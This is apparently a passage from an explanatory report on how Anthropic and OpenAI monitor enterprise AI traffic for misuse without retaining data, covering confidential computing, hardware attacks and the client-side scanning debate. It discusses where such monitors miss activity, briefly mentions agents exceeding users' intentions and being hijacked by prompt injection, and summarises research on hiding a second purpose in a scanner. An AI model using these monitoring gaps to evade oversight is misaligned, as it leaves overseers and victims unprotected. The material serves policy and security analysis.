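Under EFS, Claude answers each prompt as usual. The prompt and the answer then go into the manufacturer's cloud storage, and the manufacturer can encrypt them with its own key. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

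Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic, which includes the quotations and the criminal's requests. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. If they detect the criminal's activity, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The manufacturer's security team can collect the case from its cloud storage or have it sent to the software that collects its other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to check its own records to see what the criminal did.

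Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, runs this software when the manufacturer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service managed by Google. The data stays in that company's environment, and the manufacturer then has to trust it to let only software read the conversations.

With OpenAI's system, the records stay on infrastructure that the manufacturer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the records, encrypted with keys that the manufacturer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In either case, automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. The manufacturer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The manufacturer can appeal, and may show OpenAI some of the conversations to support its case.

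| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The customer's cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI's storage is in development |
| Who controls the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer, for records in OpenAI's storage |
| What reads all the content | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google | OpenAI's automated systems |
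| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | The full alert, whose contents OpenAI has not described |
| What the provider receives | Not published | Category and severity |
| Who acts on an alert | The customer; Anthropic has not explained its own role | OpenAI can take action, and the customer can investigate and appeal |

The biggest difference is who can respond. OpenAI gets its own signal and can act on it, even against the customer's wishes. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there". It does not say whether it also gets a copy, or whether it could suspend an account that kept triggering alerts. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It may well do the same under EFS, in which case it would know roughly as much as OpenAI.

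Both systems are designed mainly to catch serious misuse. Pogorelec reports that EFS can also detect agents exceeding their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. But leaking a price list, as in the quotation example, would look like ordinary office work and probably not trigger an alert, so a company worried about such leaks would still need its own monitor.

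### Software still reads the content

To look for patterns in records, monitoring software must at some point decrypt them or receive them in readable form, even if the customer holds the key. The exception is software that computes on encrypted data, as SealCall does, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to do that.

Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes an option for chats, projects and files in which the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it. The cloud company's audit log records each operation Anthropic performs with the key. If EFS works in a similar way, the customer could see when the software used the key, and could withdraw access. The log would not show what the software did with the text after decrypting it. A monitor that runs all day would also fill the log with routine entries, which could make an improper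 one hard to spot.

Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, describes the arrangement accurately in a testimonial: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Custody is valuable because, if Anthropic holds no copy of a bank's records, thieves can't steal them from Anthropic's storage and courts can't order Anthropic to hand over old conversations. The bank can also delete the records when its own rules require it.

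Anthropic's and OpenAI's software can still see customers' data, although people at the companies may not be able to. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, therefore overstates the change when it describes both companies as moving from a promise not to look at the data to an architecture in which they can't see it. People write and update the software. If an engineer changed the monitor to save suspicious passages, that would break the company's promise, but the customer's key would not prevent it.

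Neither company has published how its monitor gets access to the keys. One common method is for the customer's key service to release a key only to a program that can prove which software it is running. This would protect the customer's data much better than releasing the key to any program Anthropic or OpenAI chooses to run, but nothing either company has announced shows that its monitor works this way.

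They have not published error rates either, so customers don't know how many attacks the systems miss or how many alerts will be false. Anthropic has not said how long its rolling window is. The June rule set it at 30 days, but customers under EFS store the records under their own retention policies. If a customer deletes everything after a week, the monitoring might miss slower attacks.

It is also unclear whether the monitor rereads all of the customer's records each time or keeps summaries, risk scores or embeddings between readings. If the provider stores any of these, it is keeping data derived from the conversations, and embeddings in particular can reveal much of the original text.

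Comparing traffic from different customers raises the same problem, because some information would have to leave each customer's environment. A monitor might need to make this comparison to catch someone like the hacktivist in Anthropic's threat report, who rotated between stolen keys that could have belonged to several companies. Anthropic says it needs to connect activity "across time and accounts", but doesn't say whether those accounts can belong to different customers. On Amazon's and Google's services, where the data never leaves the cloud company, Anthropic presumably can't make the comparison itself.

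CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who thinks the architecture is entirely feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks the hard part is verifying it. The Next Web similarly argues that without the white paper, nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim that its system finds patterns while no employee reads the conversations. The customer quotations in Anthropic's announcement are good evidence that EFS meets the needs of large banks' compliance departments, but they are not independent evidence that it catches attacks, since Anthropic chose them and published them before the system was available.

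### The exception for child abuse images

OpenAI's staff can see some content even under zero retention. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When its systems flag an image as possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps the image so that a person can review it and, if necessary, report it. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote to the August announcement, where it also said that the practice has not changed.

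The exception covers only images, and OpenAI probably couldn't avoid it without reporting people on a program's judgment alone. Still, a classifier could flag a customer's innocent images, such as photographs of a child's injuries processed by a hospital's agent. Apple planned to wait for about thirty matches before anyone looked, but OpenAI mentions no threshold, so a single false alarm might put a patient's photograph in front of a reviewer. OpenAI has not said how often its reviewers see images that turn out to be harmless.

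According to OpenAI, other frontier model providers have the same legal duty, so Anthropic's statement that EFS requires no human review by its employees may have a similar exception. Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not mention the duty.

### Confidential computing and Private Inference

Storing data with the customer does not protect a prompt while the model is processing it. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that the prompt normally sits in the server's memory as plain text, where someone with enough control over the server could copy it.

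Running the whole model under homomorphic encryption would prevent this, but one such system cited in *OpenPcc* (2026) produces only about 0.2 tokens per second even on a graphics processor, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

Confidential computing is much faster because the processor works on unencrypted data inside an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the area's memory, so the operating system can't read it even though it controls the rest of the server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this protection should hold even against a cloud company with full administrator access.

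The customer also needs to know that the environment is real and runs the right software, since a dishonest operator could lie about either. Attestation lets the customer check. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads and signs a statement containing that hash. The customer's computer checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's records and the hash against the one it expects, and sends the data only if both checks pass.

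jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, give an unusually concrete example from sol pbc, a small company that makes a private journal app. Some users' computers are too weak to run the app's AI model, so sol pbc runs the same model for them on Microsoft's cloud. Before sending anything, the app checks a report signed by the AMD processor, a signed statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and similar evidence from the Nvidia graphics processor. It also refuses to use a processor whose firmware (its built-in software) is too old. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so sol pbc can't change what the app accepts without publishing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

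OpenAI is now testing this approach with its own models. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had started using Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted in "attested confidential environments" that even OpenAI's engineers should not be able to see into. Private Inference is in alpha, and OpenAI has not set a date for general release or, according to 凤凰网, a price. OpenAI sells it together with Private Safety Processing under the name Private Intelligence.

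Checking the hash is harder for OpenAI's customers than for sol pbc's users. A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether that software saves prompts. Someone has to read the code to find out, and OpenAI keeps its models and much of the software around them secret. Confidential computing can protect that secrecy too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes using it to stop the hardware's owner from copying a proprietary model. Cohere, a Canadian AI company with a similar product, plans to publish its serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. OpenAI says that outsiders can verify the security of Private Inference, but the reports on the pilot don't explain who can do this or what code they would see.

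WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta released in 2025, uses the same kind of isolation. It lets people use Meta's AI on their messages, and Meta promises that neither it nor WhatsApp can read them. WhatsApp already encrypted messages so that Meta could not read them, and it needed isolated hardware to add AI features without giving Meta access. OpenAI, by contrast, has always been able to read its customers' prompts while processing them. Private Inference would remove that ability and the safety checks that depend on it. Going without such checks matters more for OpenAI, because an agent with access to a frontier model can do much more damage than a feature that works on someone's chat messages.

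### Which safety checks run inside?

OpenAI has not published which safety checks run on a conversation inside Private Inference. Faisal describes Private Safety Processing as a companion system that scans for misuse, but does not say whether it runs in the same isolated environment, in a separate one, or on ordinary servers. If it runs on ordinary servers, the readable text has to leave the protected area, and OpenAI's staff could in principle access it there.

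Running the scanner inside would be better for privacy than anything else the two companies have announced. The scanner would read every prompt but could release only a category and a severity, and attestation could show customers that it had not changed since an auditor examined it. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues for this general direction in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, which rejects the idea that safety requires broad access to users' data and proposes using encryption, confidential computing and attestation to improve safety and privacy together.

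A provider has to update its detectors often because attackers change their methods, and every update changes the hash. Customers would have to approve each new version or trust OpenAI to approve it for them. Auditors would need access to the detector, but publishing it would help attackers prepare. To find patterns over several days, the isolated software would also have to save encrypted records and get the key back later.

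As with the guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested, attestation would not make the detector more accurate. It may make errors harder to fix, because OpenAI's engineers could no longer look at the conversations the detector got wrong. They would depend on test data and whatever customers chose to send them.

### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing replaces trust in the provider's staff with trust in a few chip manufacturers, and researchers keep finding weaknesses in the chips. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they observed the data passing between the processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such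 a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The team showed that this forgery also undermines the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors.

In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let someone who controlled the host machine interfere with a protected environment using software alone. AMD released a fix, and sol pbc's check for old firmware is meant to address this type of problem. The check does not help much against TEE.fail, because the manufacturers do not promise to protect against physical tampering.

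Despite these findings, confidential computing still protects customers from curious staff and many hackers, since most employees of an AI company can't physically attach equipment to a data centre's servers. It is a weaker defence against the company that owns the building, or a government that can compel that company to cooperate. Private Inference therefore gives a law firm substantial protection against a rogue OpenAI employee, but the firm should not rely on it against an intelligence agency.

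The hardware also does nothing to hide the size and timing of messages.

### Leaving the review to the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both largely solved the problem of who may read a flagged conversation by having the customer review it. A bank's security team, for example, is already allowed to see the bank's confidential records and knows which employees are supposed to be testing networks. An outside reviewer might mistake a legitimate security test for an attack. In the example of the stolen API key, the manufacturer is a victim, so it has a strong reason to investigate quickly.

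But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Gogia similarly says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Gogia adds that Private Safety Processing doesn't give a company the records it would need for a forensic investigation, so the company has to keep those itself.

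The size of the burden depends on the unpublished error rates. The made-up company from earlier had a million tool calls a day, of which its detector flagged 10,089. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or a full day's work for 105 people. If the false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, there would be about 190 alerts, which two people could check. A system that looks for patterns across sessions should raise fewer alerts than one that judges every call, so the real number may be even lower, but customers have no published figure to plan with.

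Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies have large security teams. A small medical practice or a ten-person law firm may have equally strict confidentiality duties but nobody who can investigate an alert about network exploitation. If its alerts go unread, the monitoring achieves very little. Anthropic makes fully automated review optional, so a small firm might be better off leaving it off and letting Anthropic's approved reviewers look at flagged conversations, if its professional rules allow that.

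A more serious problem is that the customer itself may be misusing the model. A criminal group can set up a company, and a real company can decide to break into a competitor's network. The attackers would then learn from a Safety Case that they had been noticed, which might help them work out which activities to disguise. A dishonest administrator who controls an honest company's storage may also be able to delete the records or read the alerts first. Anthropic has not explained what its software does if records go missing.

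Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing its customers carefully. Only eligible organisations can use EFS, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for a hacking group. The separate checks on individual requests also continue, and they can block an obviously harmful request whoever sends it. The remaining risk is a patient attacker with a respectable account, whose requests each look harmless on their own. EFS is meant to detect this kind of activity, but if the attacker is the customer, detection helps only if Anthropic also learns about it.

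OpenAI's design deals with dishonest customers better because the company gets its own signal, but it then has very little evidence on which to base decisions. Suppose OpenAI monitors 10,000 business customers and ten of them are misusing its models. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce signals for 109 customers, about 100 of them innocent. The severity rating might help rank them, but OpenAI could not read their conversations to check.

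An innocent customer could show that it did nothing wrong by sharing the flagged conversations with OpenAI. This would be voluntary, but a company whose business depends on its agents may feel it has little choice, and it would have to show OpenAI the confidential material that the system was supposed to protect. OpenAI could not infer guilt from a refusal, because a guilty customer and an honest law firm could both refuse on the grounds that the material is privileged.

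## The dispute over client-side scanning, and how far it applies to agents

A bank that uses Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring has agreed to it, and the bank's own staff review the alerts. Client-side scanning usually gives people much less choice. Under most proposals, a phone maker or messaging company would install software on everyone's device, perhaps on a government's orders, to check photos or messages and report certain matches to someone else.

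Governments became interested in client-side scanning because of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. An encrypted service such as WhatsApp or Signal can't check messages on its servers, so any check has to happen on the device. AI agents also handle messages in readable form on the device, so much of the dispute applies to them too.

### Objections and replies

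*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case against client-side scanning, published two months after Apple announced its plan. Its 14 authors, who include the public-key cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, concluded that no design would substantially help the police without putting the privacy and security of law-abiding people at undue risk.

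Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson took the other side in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Both were senior technical directors in British intelligence, Levy at the National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at its parent agency, GCHQ. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, although they thought it needed more work.

Abelson and colleagues worry most that the list of targets would grow. A system that looks for abuse images could also look for protest posters if someone added them to the list, and a software update could extend it from photos to text. They note that the EU had already cited terrorism and organised crime as reasons for wanting access, and they expect copyright owners to go to court for similar powers.

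Levy and Robinson would put several child-protection organisations, independent of any government, in charge of the list. Apple had planned something similar. This arrangement would probably stop one government from secretly adding a poster, but a parliament could still pass a law requiring a second list, and that law would be much easier to carry out once every phone had a scanner.

Users can't check the list themselves, because it contains only hashes and possessing the original images is usually a crime. Abelson and colleagues accept that cryptography might let people verify some properties of a scan, such as that every phone has the same list and that the named organisations approved it. Users would still have to trust those organisations about what the images show. Trusting them seems reasonable for abuse images, since NCMEC and its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation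 (IWF), already keep such lists, but it would be much less so for extremist material, because people disagree about what counts as extremist.

Every scanner also makes mistakes, and even a low error rate produces many of them on a large service. Suppose a messaging service carries a billion photos a day. A hash-matching system that wrongly flags one photo in a million would flag 1,000 innocent photos each day. A classifier that looks for new abuse images and wrongly flags one photo in a thousand would flag a million. Checking those at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,000 people working full time, and many of the photos would probably be innocent pictures of children.

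Levy and Robinson suggest encrypting flagged images so that only child-protection organisations can review them and the platform never sees them. This limits who sees wrongly flagged images but does not make them less common. The objection is therefore much stronger against classifiers than against matching known images, especially if the system waits for several matches, as Apple's would have.

A scanner also gives attackers another way into a device. Most devices have security flaws, and Abelson and colleagues list hostile governments, criminals and users' partners among those who might exploit software that can search a phone and report on it. A scanner would also give the organisations that supply the list and receive the reports some access to people's phones, which they don't have today. That risk remains even if the scanner comes from the phone's maker, which can already install almost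 anything through updates.

Even a scanner that made no mistakes would search the devices of people nobody suspects. Abelson and colleagues call this bulk interception and argue that any country that bans bulk interception should also ban client-side scanning. They contrast it with antivirus software, which also searches a device but does so for the device owner's benefit.

Supporters of scanning point to the children in the images, which can circulate for years. EU governments say that scanning helps identify victims, supports investigations and limits the spread of the images, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The IWF wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, preserves privacy and is already in use, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat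 Control* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that in March 2026, when the EU rules allowing such scanning were about to lapse, the head of the EU police agency Europol stressed how important the material is to criminal investigations.

These are good reasons to look for abuse images, but they are based mostly on experience with scanning on companies' servers. That experience does not show that scanning on people's devices would be safe.

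Levy and Robinson also describe a scanner that works more like antivirus software. A language model on a child's phone would look for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. It would warn the child, who could decide whether to report the conversation. This avoids many of the objections because the alert goes to the person who needs protection. But it can't catch two offenders who exchange images willingly, since neither would report the other.

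### Giving a scanner a hidden second purpose

Two research teams have tested whether someone could secretly use an image scanner for something else.

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues trained a perceptual hash that was as good as an ordinary one at finding copies of images but could also recognise one chosen person's face. It identified that person 67% of the time. Adding a single image to the list of images to detect was enough to activate this function, and that image could look like ordinary illegal content. The hash did not recognise faces in general, so an inspector who tested it for face recognition would probably find nothing. Building in the hidden function requires control over the hash's training, so the main risk comes from whoever supplies the algorithm.

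Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, studied an attacker who can influence only the list and wants to watch a place, such as a room in an art gallery, through the photos visitors take there. The researchers achieved a surveillance rate of more than 40% by altering 5% of the list. They used ordinary images in place of illegal ones.

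They also found that making a scanner better at catching altered copies of illegal images makes this kind of surveillance easier. This is a difficult trade-off for designers, since NeuralHash missed many copies it should have matched.

Apple's safeguards would have made the gallery attack harder. Hooda and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every matching photo, but under Apple's plan a visitor who took three photos would have stayed well below the threshold of thirty. Altering 5% of the list could also mean adding many entries, about 50,000 if the list held a million hashes. Adding a single image, as in the face-recognition experiment, would be much harder to notice.

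### What EU law allows

The European Commission proposed a permanent law against online child sexual abuse in May 2022. Critics call it "Chat Control" because the original version could have required companies to scan end-to-end encrypted messages. As of early December 2026, it is still a proposal. Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out, but they disagree about how far companies may scan everything else.

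*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* describes the positions of EU governments and the European Parliament, based partly on a leaked German diplomatic cable. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats.

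The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, before another round on 8 December that is supposed to conclude the talks. Important points were still open (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The IWF, by contrast, told the Irish government, which is chairing the governments' side of the talks, that children's safety is at risk unless they reach a deal "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

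Companies that scan unencrypted messages rely on a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and EU governments could not agree to extend it. A new regulation, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), restored it in July, nearly four months later, and runs until 3 April 2028.

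Scanning under this regulation is voluntary for companies. A company that scans must clearly inform its users, but the regulation does not require it to ask for their agreement.

The regulation excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Client-side scanning can check a message before it is encrypted, so the words "will be" keep such scanning outside the exemption. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France objected to the exclusion and called its wording "very broad", but agreed to the regulation so that companies could start reporting abuse again.

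Several of the regulation's other conditions would be useful for judging a monitor of AI agents. A company may not report new images or suspected grooming until a person has confirmed the suspicion. It must delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months, offer a way to complain, and publish its technology's error rates every year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's enterprise monitors do not have to meet these conditions, because the regulation covers services such as messaging and webmail.

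Software that scans text must also be unable to "deduce the substance of the content", and may detect only patterns that suggest abuse. Most useful agent monitors would probably fail this condition, because checking whether an agent should send an email requires analysing what the email says.

### Agents that read decrypted messages

End-to-end encryption protects a message only until it reaches the recipient's device. In CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University of Meknès, warns that an agent with access to the recipient's apps can then read the message, and that the sender has no way of knowing. Even if the sender has very careful privacy settings, the message could therefore end up on an AI company's servers because the recipient uses an assistant.

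The recipient may not have made a deliberate choice either. According to Benamar, Google gave its Gemini assistant access to WhatsApp on Android phones by default in July 2025, and many users learned of this only from an email. An agent built into the operating system can also work across apps, so an app's developer may be unable to keep it out. Benamar quotes Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, who warned in October 2026 that independent developers could lose the ability to offer privacy at all. She wants operating systems to let users decide whether AI may read an app's data.

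Encryption has never guaranteed that a conversation would stay between two people, because recipients can always show a message to someone else. But a person chooses which messages to forward, while an agent might read a hundred conversations to answer one question. How much this exposes depends on where the model runs, since the text need not leave the phone if the model runs there.

The objection that monitoring exposes private messages is weaker for agents like these. A scanner inside Signal would examine messages that no company could otherwise read. If an agent already sends the same messages to its provider in readable form, a monitor on the provider's servers exposes less new information, although monitoring may still lead the provider to store another copy, have a person review the messages or report them to the police.

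Agents may also leave a gap in the law. The EU's exclusion of encrypted messages limits scanning by messaging companies, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would protect a WhatsApp message that the recipient's agent has copied and sent to an AI company. A government that failed to get scanners into messaging apps might find it easier to ask AI companies for the same information.

### Actions, liability and other people's messages

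The strongest reason to treat agents differently from private messages is that an agent can take actions, and someone may need to stop it before it finishes. Unlike a photo on a phone, an agent can send money, delete files or, as in the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, break into another company's systems.

The agent's owner may also have to pay for the damage. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after a chatbot on the airline's website gave wrong information about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is less clear who would be liable if an outsider hijacked an agent through prompt injection, but a company that might be liable has a good reason to check what its agents do.

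Liability gives the owner a reason to monitor, but it is a much weaker reason for a provider or a government to read the same material. It also doesn't address the privacy of other people whose messages the agent handles. An agent's context, the text its model is working from, can include emails from customers, patients or relatives who never agreed to monitoring. A scanner on a phone has the same problem, because the phone's owner can't consent on behalf of everyone who writes to them. The EU regulation mentions abuse victims who confide in a trusted adult, and people who write to a doctor, lawyer or journalist. If an agent manages the recipient's inbox, a monitor that checks the agent's context will read these messages too.

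Consent, the choice of targets and the consequences of an alert all depend on who is watching.

| | A company watching its own agents | A provider watching its customers | A state requiring monitoring of personal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The company; employees have little choice | The customer, by accepting the terms | Perhaps nobody |
| Who sets the targets | Managers and the security team | The provider, within the law | Lawmakers or a government agency |
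| What happens after a flag | The monitor blocks the action, or staff investigate | The customer gets an alert, or the provider suspends the account or reports a crime | The police may investigate |

In all three cases, the people who write to the agent's owner usually have no say.

### A company watching its own agents

The objections to client-side scanning are weakest when a company monitors its own agents. The company gave the agents their tasks, and it can test the monitor on its own records. A monitor that looks for prompt injections protects the company, as antivirus software does. A gateway that reads all the agents' traffic would be an attractive target for thieves, but the agents already have access to the same data.

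The list of targets can still grow. A company that installed a monitor to catch leaked price lists could also use it to find employees who are contacting a union or applying for other jobs. Employees can't easily refuse, and European data protection authorities generally doubt that they can consent freely, because their employer has so much power over them.

False alarms can also be more embarrassing at work than elsewhere, because a reviewer on the employer's security team may know the person whose message they read, while a reviewer at an AI company will probably never meet them. Employers can reduce these problems by telling employees what the monitor looks for and limiting who can open flagged messages. Hiding the content from an outside auditor, as SealCall does, would not help, because employees are concerned about their own employer.

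### A provider watching its customers

A large business can negotiate with its AI provider or choose another one. Most consumers consent by clicking to accept the terms, and only a few companies offer the most capable models. The terms can also change, as Anthropic's zero-retention customers found in June 2026.

Customers can't check what a provider's monitor looks for. Some secrecy helps against attackers, but because of it customers would not know if the provider had added a target at a government's request.

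Scanning agent traffic produces many errors, much as scanning messages does. Consumers, unlike a bank, have no security team to check the alarms, so the provider has to read their conversations, ignore the alarms, or suspend accounts without checking them first.

An ordinary AI service already processes prompts in readable form, so a monitor gives the provider little new access. This changes if the model runs in isolated hardware that the provider's staff can't see into, as OpenAI intends with Private Inference. A monitor inside that hardware would resemble a scanner on an encrypted phone, because it would report on content the company otherwise couldn't read.

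Abelson and colleagues would probably treat the two alike. They count a system as a client if people intend it to be a private space, whatever technology it uses, so an isolated server in a data centre could qualify. Their questions about who controls the targets and who can check them would then apply in full. Sending the provider only a category and a severity would limit what it learns from each alert without restricting what the monitor could look for.

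### A state requiring monitoring of personal agents

None of the EU negotiating positions described above calls for this, so it is hypothetical. Every objection to client-side scanning would apply, and several would be stronger than for photos.

The list of targets would be much easier to extend. Unlike a hash matcher, a monitor for agents has to interpret text. If it is a language model with written instructions, whoever controls it could add a target by adding a sentence, without having to train a hidden second purpose into the model. Attestation could show that the instructions had not changed, but users would learn little from this if the state kept the instructions secret.

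The monitor could also see far more, because a personal agent may have access to its owner's email, calendar, bank account and medical records. An attacker who took over the monitor might reach all of them. A false alarm at work might lead to an awkward conversation, but one about a personal agent could lead to a police investigation. If ten million people's agents each did 20 tasks a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 200,000 false reports a day.

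The harm agents can do is a reason for some regulation, but a state can often regulate an action without reading everything that led to it. Banks, for example, already check payments for fraud, and can do so whether a person or an agent makes the payment. Payment checks would not catch an agent that leaks a confidential file, though.

The European Parliament's position on messages suggests a narrower approach, in which investigators could get the records of a particular suspect's agent with a judge's approval. This would miss crimes by people who are not suspected, and it would not help an innocent owner whose agent has been hijacked. A monitor that warns the owner, like the grooming alert that Levy and Robinson describe, would help that owner more than one that reports to the state.
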